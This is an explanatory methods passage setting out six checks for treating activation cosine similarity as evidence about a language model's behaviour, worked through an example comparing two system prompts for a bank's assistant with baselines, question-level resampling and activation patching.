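A study that uses a cosine as evidence about behaviour can check the result in six steps:

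1. Compute the cosine for unrelated pairs and for matched pairs by the same procedure, and report where the result falls between them.
2. Use one set of questions for the cosines and a different set for the behaviour.
3. Fix the layer in advance, using other system prompts and questions.
4. Compare the prompts' texts with an embedding model, or ask a language model to guess their effect. The cosine adds something only if it predicts behaviour better than these do.
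5. Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole questions for a claim about two particular system prompts, or whole system prompts for a claim about system prompts in general. Tokens from one response are too closely related to count as separate observations.
6. Patch or steer the activation before making a causal claim. Use an unrelated change of the same size as a control, and measure the behaviour itself, not the model's opinion of it.

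Suppose a bank's assistant runs on a long system prompt, A, and a developer writes a shorter one, B. The developer has already chosen layer 16 for the comparison, using 30 other system prompts. At that layer, the last-token activations under A and B have an average cosine similarity of 0.94 across 50 questions. The developer infers that the assistant will give risky investment advice as rarely under B as under A.

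Unrelated system prompts have an average cosine of 0.90 with A on the same questions, and paraphrases of A have 0.98. The result of 0.94 is only halfway between the two.

The developer then samples 20 responses to each of 50 new questions. The rate of risky advice is 4% under A and 11% under B, a difference of 7 percentage points. Treating all the responses as independent gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 9 points. Resampling whole questions gives a wider interval of 2 to 12 points, because a few questions produce most of the risky answers.

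To find out whether the cosine is useful for future edits, the developer tests 40 more system prompts and measures how far each one's rate of risky advice is from A's. This difference has a correlation of −0.55 with the cosine with A and −0.50 with the similarity of the texts. When the developer resamples the system prompts, the interval for the cosine's advantage runs from −0.20 to 0.30, so the cosine may predict the difference no better than text similarity does.

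Finally, the developer runs B but replaces its last-token activation at layer 16 with A's. Risky advice falls from 11% to 10%, and an unrelated change of the same size has the same effect. Patching every token of the question and the template after it lowers the rate to 5%, while the matching control lowers it only to 10%. So most of the difference that affects risky advice seems to be at token positions that the last-token cosine doesn't measure.
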